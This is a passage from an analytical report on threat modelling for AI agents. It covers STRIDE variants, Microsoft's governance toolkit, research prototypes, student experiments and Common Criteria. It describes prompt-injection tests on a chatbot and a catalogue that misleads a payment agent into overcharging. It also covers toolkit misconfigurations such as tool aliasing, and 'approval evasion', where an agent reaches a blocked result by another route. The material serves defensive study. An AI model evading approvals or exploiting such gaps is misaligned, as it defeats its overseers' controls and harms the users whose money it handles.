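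The 2026 framework from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz is also called STRIDE-AI, but it is separate from Mauri and Damiani's method, and the paper doesn't cite them. The framework gives each STRIDE category a new meaning for AI. For example, information disclosure becomes recovering training data through repeated questions, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training. The main table has a rationale and an example for each category but no column for mitigations or responses. The team selects mitigations later, according to a risk score.

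Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. They prepared 50 hostile prompts, ten of each of five kinds, and ran each prompt three times. The attack success rate was 80 per cent. It fell to 15 per cent after they stripped markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved and put tags around the e-mails to mark them as data.

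The drop is large, but the test was small, with only 30 runs of each kind of attack. The reported success rates of 75 and 85 per cent for two of the kinds would mean 22.5 and 25.5 successes, so the figures are presumably rounded. The paper reports no attacks designed to get around the new defences. The reviewers also judged success from what the chatbot wrote. In one case it announced that it had made a customer an administrator, then printed a list of users and passwords. That reply would count as a success even if the chatbot had invented all of it. Testing a required response such as "no e-mail can change a customer's permissions" would require checking the actual permissions.

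Some catalogues come closer to testable wording. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, publishes a table that matches agents' capabilities with risks and controls. For agents that run code, one control is to scan for known vulnerabilities and block execution if any are rated high or critical. A tester can check this by submitting code with such a vulnerability. The table is vaguer about agents that behave deceptively in pursuit of other goals. The control is to give the agent a scratchpad for its inner thoughts, with no indication of who reads it or what must happen if it reveals deception.

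### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* covers software that a company would put around an agent. The toolkit checks proposed actions against policies, verifies agents' identities, isolates running code and watches for failures. The threat model marks four trust boundaries, where the agent interacts with people, other agents, tools, and the systems that build and release software. It treats the boundary with tools as the riskiest, because an attacker who gets past the controls there may be able to run code or steal data.

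The STRIDE table gives an example risk and the main mitigations for each category. For repudiation, the example is a user or agent who denies having taken a high-risk action, and the mitigations include an audit trail that nobody can alter and tools for replaying events. A second table matches six threats with the four parts of the toolkit, and 23 of its 24 cells list some form of control. The cells for prompt injection include policy checks, approval gates, containment and signals of unusual behaviour.

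The manufacturer could learn from these tables which parts of the toolkit might help with T1, but not whether the system would refuse the change of bank details. That depends on the policy the manufacturer writes and on whether the toolkit has loaded it. If the toolkit hasn't loaded any policy, it allows every action by default.

Microsoft lists this as one of four configuration states in which an agent may run without effective governance. Another is permissive mode, which allows all actions by default and which developers should use only for development and testing. The other two are easier to miss:

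- **Tool aliasing.** Suppose a rule blocks a tool called "change bank details", and a developer registers the same tool as "update supplier". A rule that goes by the exact name no longer applies.
- **Import-only governance.** A developer includes the toolkit in a program but never configures a policy. The program appears to have governance and has none.

The recommended remedy for aliasing is strict mode, which blocks any tool the policy doesn't recognise. Strict mode follows the "fail closed" principle behind T1, but the operator has to choose it. Someone who read only the STRIDE table would have no reason to check whether the operator had done so. The table's row for elevation of privilege lists allow and deny rules among the mitigations, which is accurate for an installation that has rules.

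Microsoft credits Periculo, an outside firm, with discovering these four states, so the table reflects some independent scrutiny of the toolkit. That scrutiny did not cover the manufacturer's installation. The residual risks include this gap, policies that are valid but too permissive, and reviewers who approve unsafe actions under time pressure. The toolkit also doesn't revoke credentials that an agent keeps between tasks in a session, so the payment agent might retain access it no longer needs. Although Microsoft can list these risks, only someone at the manufacturer can accept them on its behalf.

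### Three research prototypes

Three papers publish threat tables for systems with a similar purpose. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for coordinating agents that may belong to different organisations, and lists twelve threats to it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that stands between a model and the tools on a user's computer, and lists eight threats to it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a single decision point whose decisions are enforced by a company's existing controls, and lists seven threats.

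All three explicitly limit their claims. The status note on AOS reads, "It does not claim benchmark superiority or universal completeness." Jin and colleagues write that Agentao "does not provide formal safety guarantees". Tallam writes that the properties the architecture should always preserve are "argued structurally, not formally proved".

Prompt injection appears in all three tables, as it does in most of the recent ones, so it is a convenient row to compare:

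| Published table | Columns | What it offers against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (toolkit) | Threat, and one column for each part of the toolkit | Policy checks, approval gates, containment, monitoring |
| Bandara and colleagues | Category, component, description, mitigation | A mitigation that the program writes for each diagram |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | STRIDE category, AI version, rationale, example | Nothing in the table; mitigations come later |
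| Sharma and Shah | Threat, example, architectural controls | An unchangeable record of the original request, policy checks, questions to a person |
| Jin and colleagues | Threat, example, runtime concern | Separation of data from authority |
| Tallam | Threat, locus, mediation points | Checks when the agent forms a plan and when it retrieves information |

No entry in the last column is a required response in the sense of T1. For example, a tester who reads "separation of data from authority" doesn't know which action the system must refuse.

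The prototypes do have stricter rules outside their tables. Sharma and Shah require that no "consequential" action proceed without valid authority and a policy decision. A tester could attempt such an action and see whether the system refuses. But Sharma and Shah acknowledge that the rule relies on tools declaring their own side effects. If a tool that changes bank details declares no side effects, the rule doesn't cover it, and other controls have to catch the change.

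Agentao also depends on labels. Jin and colleagues publish the procedure that decides whether a tool call runs. It rejects malformed calls and unknown tools, then checks several sets of rules. If a valid call matches none of them, the program asks for confirmation when the tool carries a label requiring it, and otherwise allows the call. The table lists fail-closed execution as a concern for irreversible actions, but a bank change that matches no rule could run without a person's confirmation if the tool is labelled incorrectly.

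The papers also differ over threats from the AI system itself. Jin and colleagues treat the model as unreliable and open to manipulation, but not as malicious. Tallam aims to restrict what the agent can do whether or not the model is aligned (has goals that match those of its makers). Tallam also leaves out denial of service, so someone who relied on that table alone would have no equivalent of T6, the flood of invoices.

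### What makes a table a research baseline

These three tables are research baselines. Each describes an abstract system or a prototype, and the authors state what they excluded and ran any tests themselves. Tallam tested the core of the decision engine and found that agents never received more authority than the chain of delegation allowed, but left a test of the full system against a live agent benchmark for later work. Sharma and Shah present no large-scale evaluation. No company is operating any of these systems with its own staff, data and settings, so nobody can accept the residual risk, and no independent body has checked a deployment.

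These documents can be mistaken for assessments of finished products because they use similar vocabulary. Tallam's title refers to production agents, but the paper doesn't assess one. Sharma and Shah include a sample conformance statement for their reference implementation, which looks a little like a certificate but is the implementer's own declaration. It lists "kernel assurance", meaning enforcement in the core of the computer's operating system, as unsupported or experimental. The architecture's threat table still has a row for attacks that escape kernel-enforced restrictions, because the row describes what a complete system should have, not what the existing code does.

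*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) calls this kind of mistake over-claiming, defined as reading evidence from a bounded experiment as a guarantee about deployment. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in the real world because the simulator idealised its gripper and timing. The paper proposes that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. Under that rule, perfect results for a prototype's decision engine would not support a claim about the payment agent if nobody had tested the engine with the manufacturer's own tools.

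Research baselines still have several uses, one of which is to provide a shared vocabulary. Tallam and Jin et al. both discuss the "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. T1 fits this description, so the manufacturer's team can use the term to find decades of work on the problem.

Another use is comparing designs under the same conditions. Tallam recommends AgentDojo, a public benchmark of e-mail, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. He cites AgentDojo results for CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted data from influencing an agent's sequence of actions. An agent completes 77 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. Since both figures come from the same benchmark, they give some idea of how much the protection reduces usefulness, though the reduction could be quite different for paying invoices.

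A baseline can also supply tests. One of Tallam's threats is approval evasion, in which a rule requires approval for a named action and the agent reaches the same result by another route. The manufacturer could test T1 for this using only Tallam's table, without the prototype. The tester would e-mail the agent, asking it to create a second record for an existing supplier with a new account number. T1 requires a phone call only for changes to a supplier's bank details, so the service might accept the new record without one. If it did, the team would have to extend the row to cover any action that decides where a supplier's money goes.

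### Should companies publish their threat models?

The manufacturer might ask its software suppliers for their threat tables, and its own customers might ask for the table it has written. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that technology makers should routinely publish such tables. Customers could then check whether the threats that concern them were among those the designers had anticipated. A company that combines several products could see which checks each component already performs and which it must add itself. Without the table, customers have to reconstruct the analysis themselves, and even the full source code may not record why the designers made their choices.

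Projects that have published threat models include Kubernetes, the cURL file-transfer tool and Meta's Private Processing, a protected environment for AI. According to Kohnfelder and Shostack, publication improved discussion of the trade-offs in such projects. They base this on experience and argument, without a formal survey or a measured effect on security.

They also call for the mitigations to be public, since readers otherwise can't judge whether the makers did a good job. In an absurd extreme, they say, a published threat model could be one sentence claiming that the makers had fully mitigated every threat they discovered. They would keep resolved threats in the document too, because a reader who doesn't see an obvious threat may assume nobody considered it.

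Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that if publishing a threat model would really help attackers, the document has probably exposed a vulnerability that the makers should fix. They add that determined attackers do their own analysis, and cite the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which succeeded despite the secrecy around the site. They accept that any disclosure may help attackers slightly and that publishing a missing or weak mitigation is dangerous. They recommend that companies remove names, trade secrets and internal details before publication, and then reread the document from an attacker's point of view.

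An attacker who reads about the toolkit's default in the threat model learns to look for installations with no policy loaded. Operators learn to check for the same thing, and can then fix it in minutes. The default is also visible in the toolkit's public code, so leaving it out of the threat model would mostly have kept it from operators.

Regulation may settle part of the argument over publication. From late 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many manufacturers to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation. Manufacturers prepare this documentation mainly for the authorities, and the Act doesn't oblige them to publish all of it, so Kohnfelder and Shostack seem to go too far in saying that this amounts to requiring publication. The Act does require manufacturers to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity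 risks.

Their reply to the road-map objection is most convincing for product designs, where the makers can repair what the document reveals. It is weaker for a risk that a company has accepted, such as the small overpayments in T2. There may be nothing to repair, but a dishonest supplier who read that row would know how much to add to a bill. The manufacturer could publish the threat and the comparison with open orders, but leave out the size of the overpayment it accepts.

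## Experiments and field studies of threat modelling

A published threat table doesn't show which threats its authors missed or how many of the listed threats could really happen. Researchers have tried to measure both by giving several teams the same system to analyse and comparing their answers with a reference list written by more experienced people. Most of these teams have been students. They find some real threats, miss many others and report a good deal that is wrong. Newer studies run similar tests on language models, which can now write threat tables.

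### How researchers score a threat analysis

Suppose some experts use the payment agent's eight-row table as their reference list. A student team analyses the same system for two and a half hours and reports ten threats. Five match rows in the table, so they are *true positives* (TP). The other five match nothing and are *false positives* (FP). The team has overlooked three of the eight rows, which are *false negatives* (FN). These counts give three measures:

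- **Precision** is the share of the reported threats that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 5 / (5 + 5) = 50 per cent.
- **Recall** is the share of the reference list that the team found: TP / (TP + FN) = 5 / (5 + 3) = 62.5 per cent.
- **Productivity** is the number of correct threats per hour: TP / hours = 5 / 2.5 = 2.

A second team might report only T1 and T3 and stop after an hour. Its precision would be 100 per cent and its productivity also 2, but its recall would be 25 per cent. The manufacturer would probably prefer the first team's list, even though dismissing its five false positives would take time, because the second team's list leaves out six ways of losing money or data.

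All three measures depend on the reference list, and experts can leave threats out of it. The eight-row table, for example, omits an attacker who first changes a supplier's phone number and then requests the change of bank details. If that attack was among the first team's ten threats, the experts would have marked it wrong. Adding it to the reference list would raise the team's precision to 60 per cent (6 of 10) and its recall to 67 per cent (6 of 9), although the team's work hasn't changed. Recall measured in this way is the share of the experts' threats that a team finds, and nobody can calculate the team's share of all the threats that exist.

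### Student teams and STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* as the first attempt to quantify the costs and effectiveness of STRIDE, which was already in routine use on Microsoft's products. They observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams on an online publishing system for newspapers. The documentation was about 50 pages long, and only three teams analysed the whole system. The others each analysed a part of it, such as the functions for journalists and managers.

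Each team drew a data-flow diagram, listed its security assumptions and worked through Microsoft's threat checklists for each kind of element. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a similar system that already had login and permission controls. Scandariato and colleagues wanted to know whether the earlier results held for a more developed design.

They concluded that STRIDE is not difficult to learn or carry out, but takes a relatively long time and leaves many threats undetected. The students had chosen the course and tended to be well motivated, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain the missed threats. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students would have missed fewer threats with another method or with no method.

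*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) describes an experiment with 110 students, in which some teams applied STRIDE element by element and others applied it interaction by interaction. Mbaka and Tuma later repeated the experiment with 45 master's students, whom they divided at random between the two variants. The students worked in 22 teams, all but one of them pairs, and analysed a system that lets people monitor their homes remotely.

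| Average per team | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Hours | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The per-element teams did slightly better in 2018 and the per-interaction teams did slightly better in the replication, but the differences in productivity and precision were not statistically significant in either experiment. The replication's teams found fewer correct threats overall, which Mbaka and Tuma attribute to the teams having two members instead of four or five. These teams also had about half as much time.

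Mbaka and Tuma also ran an equivalence test, because an experiment that finds no difference between two methods may have been too small or noisy to detect one. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the methods differ by more than a chosen margin, and rejects it only if the data are strong enough. The margins were 0.5 correct threats per hour for productivity and 5 percentage points for precision. The p-values were about 0.72 and 0.40, both above the usual limit of 0.05, so the test did not show equivalence on either measure.

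The results are inconclusive, although Mbaka and Tuma conclude from them that the two variants are not equivalent. Precision varied so much between teams, from 0 to 87 per cent, that 22 teams could not have shown equivalence within 5 percentage points even if the two averages had been identical. An experiment with that much variation would need roughly 500 teams for each variant to have a good chance of showing it. These results give a company little basis for choosing between the variants, so it can reasonably use the one its staff prefer. In the replication, most per-element teams said they did not like their method, while the per-interaction teams "quite liked" theirs.

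The 2018 experiment found a significant difference in recall between the variants, but the replication didn't measure recall, so it is unknown whether the result would hold up with other students. Low recall means overlooked threats, which are probably what a company should worry about most.

The 22 teams in the replication reported 353 threats, of which 123 (35 per cent) were correct. The averages in the table are higher because they give each team equal weight, so the team that reported 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones affects them less. Some of the errors were matters of form, since the markers counted a threat as incorrect if the team had left out the description or the assumptions. At least one team in each group did this many times. The productivity figures are also rough. The class lasted two hours, but one team's recorded time is nearly five and a half hours, perhaps because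 the clock ran until the team submitted a final questionnaire.

Both groups reported fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four kinds. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that students may not understand how an attacker could carry them out. Overlooking these threats would be a serious weakness in the analysis of an AI agent. T7, in which an e-mail tells the payment agent to approve its own draft, is an elevation of privilege and one of the threats the manufacturer would least like to miss. Tuma and Mbaka (2022) note in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* that experts have tended to cover the categories more evenly than non-experts.

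### Do the results apply to professionals?

Many of these experiments use students. Mbaka and Tuma examined 15 replications of software experiments, including their own, and found that 11 used only academic participants. Students are convenient, and Scandariato and colleagues point out that they are well suited to showing how hard a method is to learn. But they usually see the system for the first time in the experiment. The manufacturer's accounts clerk would know from experience that suppliers sometimes send the same invoice twice, and might suggest T8 without any security training.

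Le calls evidence "limited" when the population studied differs materially from the enterprise population the claim is about. By that definition, the student experiments provide limited evidence about companies. They are better evidence about newly trained staff, whom companies may well have to rely on when security specialists are scarce.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies. Three of the researchers worked at Volvo Group. Teams using STRIDE assess risk at the end, while those using eSTRIDE assess it earlier so that they can concentrate on the most valuable assets from the start. Participants found threats at the same rate with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats and fewer of medium and low priority.

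The researchers would have seen no difference if they had measured only productivity. The result favours discussing risk early when a company has little time. The payment agent's team might start with everything that can send money to the wrong account and leave late acknowledgements until the end. Some lesser threats would then go unrecorded, and the team could be wrong about which threats are lesser.

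Security expertise also had a small effect on the quality of the analysis. This is mildly encouraging for companies with few specialists, though two case studies can't establish whether the effect is as small elsewhere.

### Tables, diagrams and other formats

Katsiaryna Labunets and colleagues have run several experiments on questions such as whether threats are harder to understand in a table than in a drawing. According to Mbaka and Tuma, the first compared CORAS, a visual method of risk assessment, with SREP, a textual one. The visual method was more effective for identifying threats. When the researchers repeated the comparison with students, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and security controls identified.

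CORAS and SREP are complete methods, so the first result might have come from something other than the diagrams. *On the equivalence between graphical and tabular representations for security risk assessment* (Labunets, Massacci and Paci, 2017) later compared tables and diagrams more directly, and found them equivalent both in how well people performed and in how useful people thought they were.

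These results give a team no reason to avoid a threat table. They also suggest that redrawing a finished table as a diagram would waste time unless readers ask for it. They don't make the data-flow diagram redundant, because it helps people find the threats. A comparison of formats also can't show which columns a table should have.

Some formats may be better for particular tasks. Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe step by step how someone could abuse a system. The students in their study did better with attack trees. Practitioners studied by Karpati and colleagues (2014) found more threats with attack trees, but the difference was not statistically significant.

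An older study by Diallo and colleagues (2006), which applied the Common Criteria, attack trees and misuse cases to wireless hotspots, is unusual in including the Common Criteria. The researchers judged the Common Criteria complex to learn but easy to analyse. They found misuse cases easier to learn, but the output was not easy to read. The study compared ways to specify security requirements and did not test whether a product with a certificate is safer than one with a good attack tree.

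### Deciding which threats are real

In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) planned an experiment to find out what helps people decide which threats on a list of possible threats are real. The paper is a registered report, meaning the researchers publish the design before collecting the main data. They intended to recruit practitioners, and first ran a pilot with 41 master's students.

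Each student read about two common tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software with Kubernetes. For each task they received a list of ten possible threats, five real and five bogus. Some students could consult a data-flow diagram, some a language model, some both and some neither. The last column of the table combines the pilot's averages into a score out of 20, with one point for each real threat accepted or bogus threat rejected.

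| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The students who used the language model accepted more threats, both real and bogus. Those who had only the model found almost all the real threats, but they accepted so many bogus ones that they scored barely better than students with no help. The group with both aids did worst, while accepting every threat as real would have scored 10.

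All the students with access to the model accepted its first advice, and most were new to security or had only attended lectures on it. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than the models available in 2026. A current model might reject more of the bogus threats, but it wouldn't necessarily make people check its answers.

The diagram didn't help either. Students who had one recognised fewer real threats on average (p = 0.048, just under the usual limit for statistical significance). Mbaka and Tuma nonetheless describe this as no major difference, and caution that the pilot is small. With only about ten students in each group, one or two who misunderstood the task could have changed the averages. The diagrams were also fairly complicated, with ten elements and 16 data flows each, and may have distracted students with limited time.

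The pilot also shows how difficult it is to write a reference list. In one bogus threat, an attacker who has not logged in adds code to the GitHub repository. The researchers call this threat bogus because GitHub lets owners set rules to protect a repository's branches, but an owner may not have set them. Although the threat may still be bogus for other reasons, a student judging it would have had to guess how the repository was configured. A company analysing its own system could look up the setting.

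### Threat models written by language models

Two tools that generate threat models for AI systems, ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI, have had little outside testing. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) considered using both in a comparison but found no public materials for reproducing the analyses, so they used the open-source program STRIDE-GPT instead.

Aviv and colleagues studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed payment orders. They first used the MAESTRO method to write their own 48-entry catalogue of threats to the protocol, covering five ways of setting up a system. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant's agent. Others involve teams of agents, a marketplace with several sellers, or a tool server that the shopper's and merchant's agents share.

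Aviv and colleagues then ran STRIDE-GPT once for each of the five arrangements. The program received a description of the protocol but none of the catalogue's threats, and produced 124 threat scenarios. A second language model compared these scenarios with the catalogue's 48 entries. After checking its positive judgements, the researchers counted 19 entries as fully covered, 13 as partly covered and 16 as missed. The program found 66.7 per cent of the entries (32 of 48) if partial matches are included, and about 40 per cent if they are not.

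Coverage varied by type of threat. STRIDE-GPT recovered eight of the nine threats, such as theft of a signing key, that make the wrong party appear to have authorised something. It recovered three of the seven accountability threats, such as a marketplace's name hiding the seller who set the terms. The students also reported relatively few repudiation threats, so STRIDE's repudiation category may not prompt enough ideas about missing records, whoever is using it. Seven accountability threats are too few to be confident about that.

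The figure of 66.7 per cent is less precise than it looks, for several reasons:

- Aviv and colleagues reviewed the language model's positive judgements but not its judgements that an entry was missing. Two outside annotators did examine the 16 missed entries, but their task was to decide whether each was a valid and distinct threat. If the model had overlooked a match, nobody was asked to find it, so recall could be higher than reported.
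- The catalogue and the STRIDE-GPT runs used the same definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties, which could have made them agree more than two independent analyses would.
- There was only one run for each arrangement. Another set of runs might have recovered more entries or fewer.
- No human team analysed the protocol for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the program did well or badly by human standards.

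All 124 scenarios matched at least one entry in the catalogue. This is some evidence that the catalogue is broad, since a different method produced no scenarios outside it. It is weaker evidence of precision, because a scenario could match an entry and still describe the attack vaguely or get a detail wrong.

Some entries in threat models are supported by evidence as well as opinion. Aviv and colleagues rated eight threats as high-risk and carried out attacks that used all of them. In one attack, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that the purchase may need an authorisation of up to $80, and the software that should have rejected this claim accepts it. The approval request shows the user the $80 limit and describes it as headroom for the checkout. The user approves on that basis, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera. Every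 signature is valid. No complete public deployment of the protocol existed, so the researchers ran the attacks on a system they had built. A real deployment might have checks that theirs lacked.

They also built a scanner that looks for the catalogue's threats in a working implementation. It detected 14 of 18 cases in their test system. It found some cases only by reading the code, others only by comparing the rules that different parts of the system followed, and one only by attacking a running copy. The evaluation measured the scanner's recall but not its false alarm rate, which a company would want to know before asking programmers to act on its findings.

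A program's output can also be compared with threat models that experts have already published. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, which uses a language model to produce threats, mitigations and suggested tests, and compared more than 8,000 of its threats with 243 that experts had identified in 15 case studies. The program's descriptions were easier to read than the experts' and close to them in meaning. It linked 85.4 per cent of its threats to techniques in ATT&CK.

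None of these three results is the same as precision or recall. Similarity software may give a high score to two sentences about changing a supplier's bank details, even if one says the agent can do it and the other says it can't. A link to ATT&CK shows that attackers use a technique somewhere, but not that it would work on this system. The program also produced more than 30 threats for every one from the experts. Some of the extra threats may be useful discoveries and many are probably repetitions, but someone would have to read them to find out.

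For now, the manufacturer could sensibly use such a program for further suggestions after its own team has finished. If people saw the program's list first, they might stop there, as the students in the pilot did with the first advice they received. Someone who knows the payment system would still have to check each suggestion.

### Can people agree on severity?

Aviv and colleagues also tested whether different people would give the same threat the same severity. They used a scoring system for AI from OWASP called AIVSS, which combines two scores. The first is the threat's score under CVSS, a standard system for rating software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The second adds up ten factors that may make an attack on an agent worse, such as its use of tools and how unpredictable it is. Each factor counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. With the settings in this study, the formula was:

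AIVSS = (CVSS + agent factors) / 2 × 0.97

The multiplier of 0.97 applies because researchers had demonstrated the attacks but nobody had seen them used against a real deployment. Misleading an agent with false catalogue text has a CVSS score of 8.3 and agent factors of 6.5, so its final score is 7.2, in the High band, which starts at 7.0. Reusing an old payment authorisation has a higher CVSS score, 8.9, but its agent factors are only 4.0 when a single agent is involved, so its final score is 6.3, or Medium.

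The formula gives half the weight to features of agents, so the threat that is more severe by ordinary standards ranks lower. That may be sensible if those features make an attack harder to control, but a conventional attack that reuses an authorisation can still lose a company money. The risk priority number had a similar problem.

One person had assigned the original scores. Eight others, from universities and industry, then applied the same rules to a sample of 25 threats. Each rated 15 of them by filling in the separate metrics, without calculating a total or choosing a band. Their answers produced the same band as the original scores in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5 per cent.

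This is high agreement, though some of it was to be expected. There are only a few bands, and 40 of the 48 threats in the catalogue never reach High, so people who disagree about several metrics can easily arrive at the same band. Two measures that allow for chance agreement, and give partial credit for choosing a neighbouring band, are Gwet's AC2, which came to 0.98, and Krippendorff's alpha, which came to 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The alpha figure is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

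The participants had detailed rules and two practice examples, and knew which arrangement of agents each threat concerned. Teams scoring threats from 1 to 10 in a blank spreadsheet would probably agree less. Even with good rules, agreement shows that the scores are repeatable, which is useful if two departments need to compare their tables, but not that threats with high scores do more damage in practice.

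### Threat modelling at work

Workplace studies have looked at whether ordinary staff can do threat modelling and whether it fits in with the rest of their jobs. Stevens and colleagues introduced it to an organisation in New York City that had not used it before. According to Tuma and Mbaka, 25 practitioners attended classroom sessions, answered surveys and learned Center of Gravity, a technique from military strategy that starts from risk. Their results were very accurate.

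The practitioners did much better than the student teams, possibly because they presumably knew their organisation well, whereas the students in the replication had received their materials only the day before. The practitioners also used a different method, which may have helped. A case study with no comparison group can't separate these explanations, and accuracy doesn't measure how many threats people overlooked. But the study does suggest that a short course can be enough to get working professionals started.

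Bernsmed and Jaatun (2019) interviewed people in four Norwegian organisations that used agile development, in which teams build and release software in short cycles. Interviewees thought threat analysis was worth doing despite the amount of manual work, and that it made products more secure. However, developers often lacked the expertise, and a systematic method was hard to fit into agile development. A related case study by Cruzes, Bernsmed and colleagues (2018) followed five agile projects in one company and listed 21 challenges.

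Revisiting all 42 cells of the table every two weeks is a lot of work. The manufacturer could instead review only the rows that a change affects, for example T1 and T2 when a programmer alters how the agent reads invoices. This would save time but could miss an attack that combines the change with an older part of the system.

Another common difficulty is knowing when to stop. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) report that threat analysis has no agreed definition of "done", so practitioners often recheck the same material to reassure themselves that they haven't missed anything important. The experiments don't provide a stopping rule either. A team can't calculate its own recall because it has no reference list of threats, and having one would make the analysis unnecessary.

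Companies seem to be doing more threat modelling. Mbaka and Tuma cite an industry study of 128 organisations in which architectural threat and risk analysis had grown by more than 65 per cent. However, Grofsky cites a 2023 survey in which only 10 per cent of IT leaders felt confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) also covers threat modelling in general. None of these sources gives a figure for AI systems, so a buyer can't assume that a supplier which models threats to its website has done the same for its AI agent.

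Few studies follow a product long enough to see whether threat modelling reduces breaches, so interviewees' belief that it makes products more secure is plausible but largely untested. The experiments with students end when the teams hand in their lists of threats. Breaches are also rare at any one company. The manufacturer might go five years without losing a payment because its queue for bank changes works, or because nobody has tried to steal one.

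Researchers would need to compare many companies, and those that model threats probably differ in other ways, such as how quickly they install updates. Researchers would also need incident records, which companies are often reluctant to share. Le mentions an early paper on why there was so little research into companies' information security. It mainly reported a failed attempt to collect the data.

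## How a formal security evaluation works

A team that writes a threat table usually decides for itself when the table is good enough. In a formal evaluation, the team also has to satisfy an outside laboratory, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard also published as ISO/IEC 15408, sets out this process for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The latest edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the same headings for threats, assumptions and objectives.

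Government agencies use security certificates because they can't inspect the internals of everything they buy. More than thirty countries recognise these certificates. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), an analysis of how security evaluations go wrong, reports that they routinely take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### The documents and the people

Suppose a software company sells the payment service that the manufacturer uses with its AI agent, and wants a certificate so that government agencies will buy the service too. The vendor first chooses the *target of evaluation*, which is what the laboratory will examine. The target may be a whole product, several products or part of one, such as a database application without the software on users' computers. Everything outside it is the *operational environment*. The vendor chooses the payment service, including its supplier register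 and payment log, and leaves out the agent.

The vendor then writes a *Security Target*, which states what the target does for security, and the laboratory judges the target against this document. A *Protection Profile* is a similar document for a type of product, such as network devices. A vendor can claim that its product conforms to a Protection Profile, which lets customers compare it with other products whose vendors make the same claim.

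The *evaluated configuration* is the version and settings that the laboratory tests. The vendor has to provide instructions that a competent administrator can follow to set up that configuration, which may involve switching features off.

An *assurance level* describes how thoroughly the laboratory examines a product. The traditional scale runs from Evaluation Assurance Level 1 to 7. At higher levels, the laboratory studies the design more closely and attempts stronger attacks, but the product doesn't necessarily have more security functions. The US scheme has dropped these levels and evaluates every product in a category against the same Protection Profile, with nothing added or left out. This makes products easier to compare, but vendors can no longer choose a deeper examination.

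The vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which follows a published methodology and records its findings in an Evaluation Technical Report. The national scheme reviews this report and issues the certificate. The scheme publishes the Security Target and a Certification Report but keeps the technical report private. Security economists have criticised the vendor's power to choose the laboratory, since a strict laboratory could lose business.

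### The threat table inside a Security Target

A Security Target contains something close to a threat table, spread over several lists. In the outline in atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), which comes from an evaluation laboratory, three of these lists define the security problem:

- **Threats.** Each threat has an asset, a source of harm and a harmful action. The Common Criteria counts accidents and computer processes among the possible sources, so an AI agent that goes wrong without an attacker also fits.
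- **Policies.** These are rules that the customer or a regulator imposes, for example that only administrators with a certain clearance may manage a file server.
- **Assumptions.** These are conditions in the environment that the product relies on, for example that users don't write down their passwords.

The *security objectives* come next and describe the solution in ordinary language. Some are for the target and the rest are for its environment. The laboratory checks whether the target achieves its objectives but doesn't check the environment.

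The vendor has to show that every threat, policy and assumption has at least one objective, and that every objective addresses at least one of them. An objective for the target can't address an assumption, because assumptions concern only the environment. The vendor also writes a rationale explaining why the objectives would be enough, which can be very short. In the standard's example, the threat is that someone reads confidential information on its way from A to B, and the objective is that the target keeps the information confidential. The rationale is one sentence stating that the objective directly counters the threat.

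The vendor then translates each objective for the target into functional requirements from a standard catalogue, again providing a mapping and a rationale. Many catalogue entries have blanks for the vendor to fill in, such as the number of failed logins the product must detect. Some entries depend on others, which makes it harder to leave out a requirement by mistake. A second catalogue supplies the assurance requirements, which describe how the laboratory will examine the product.

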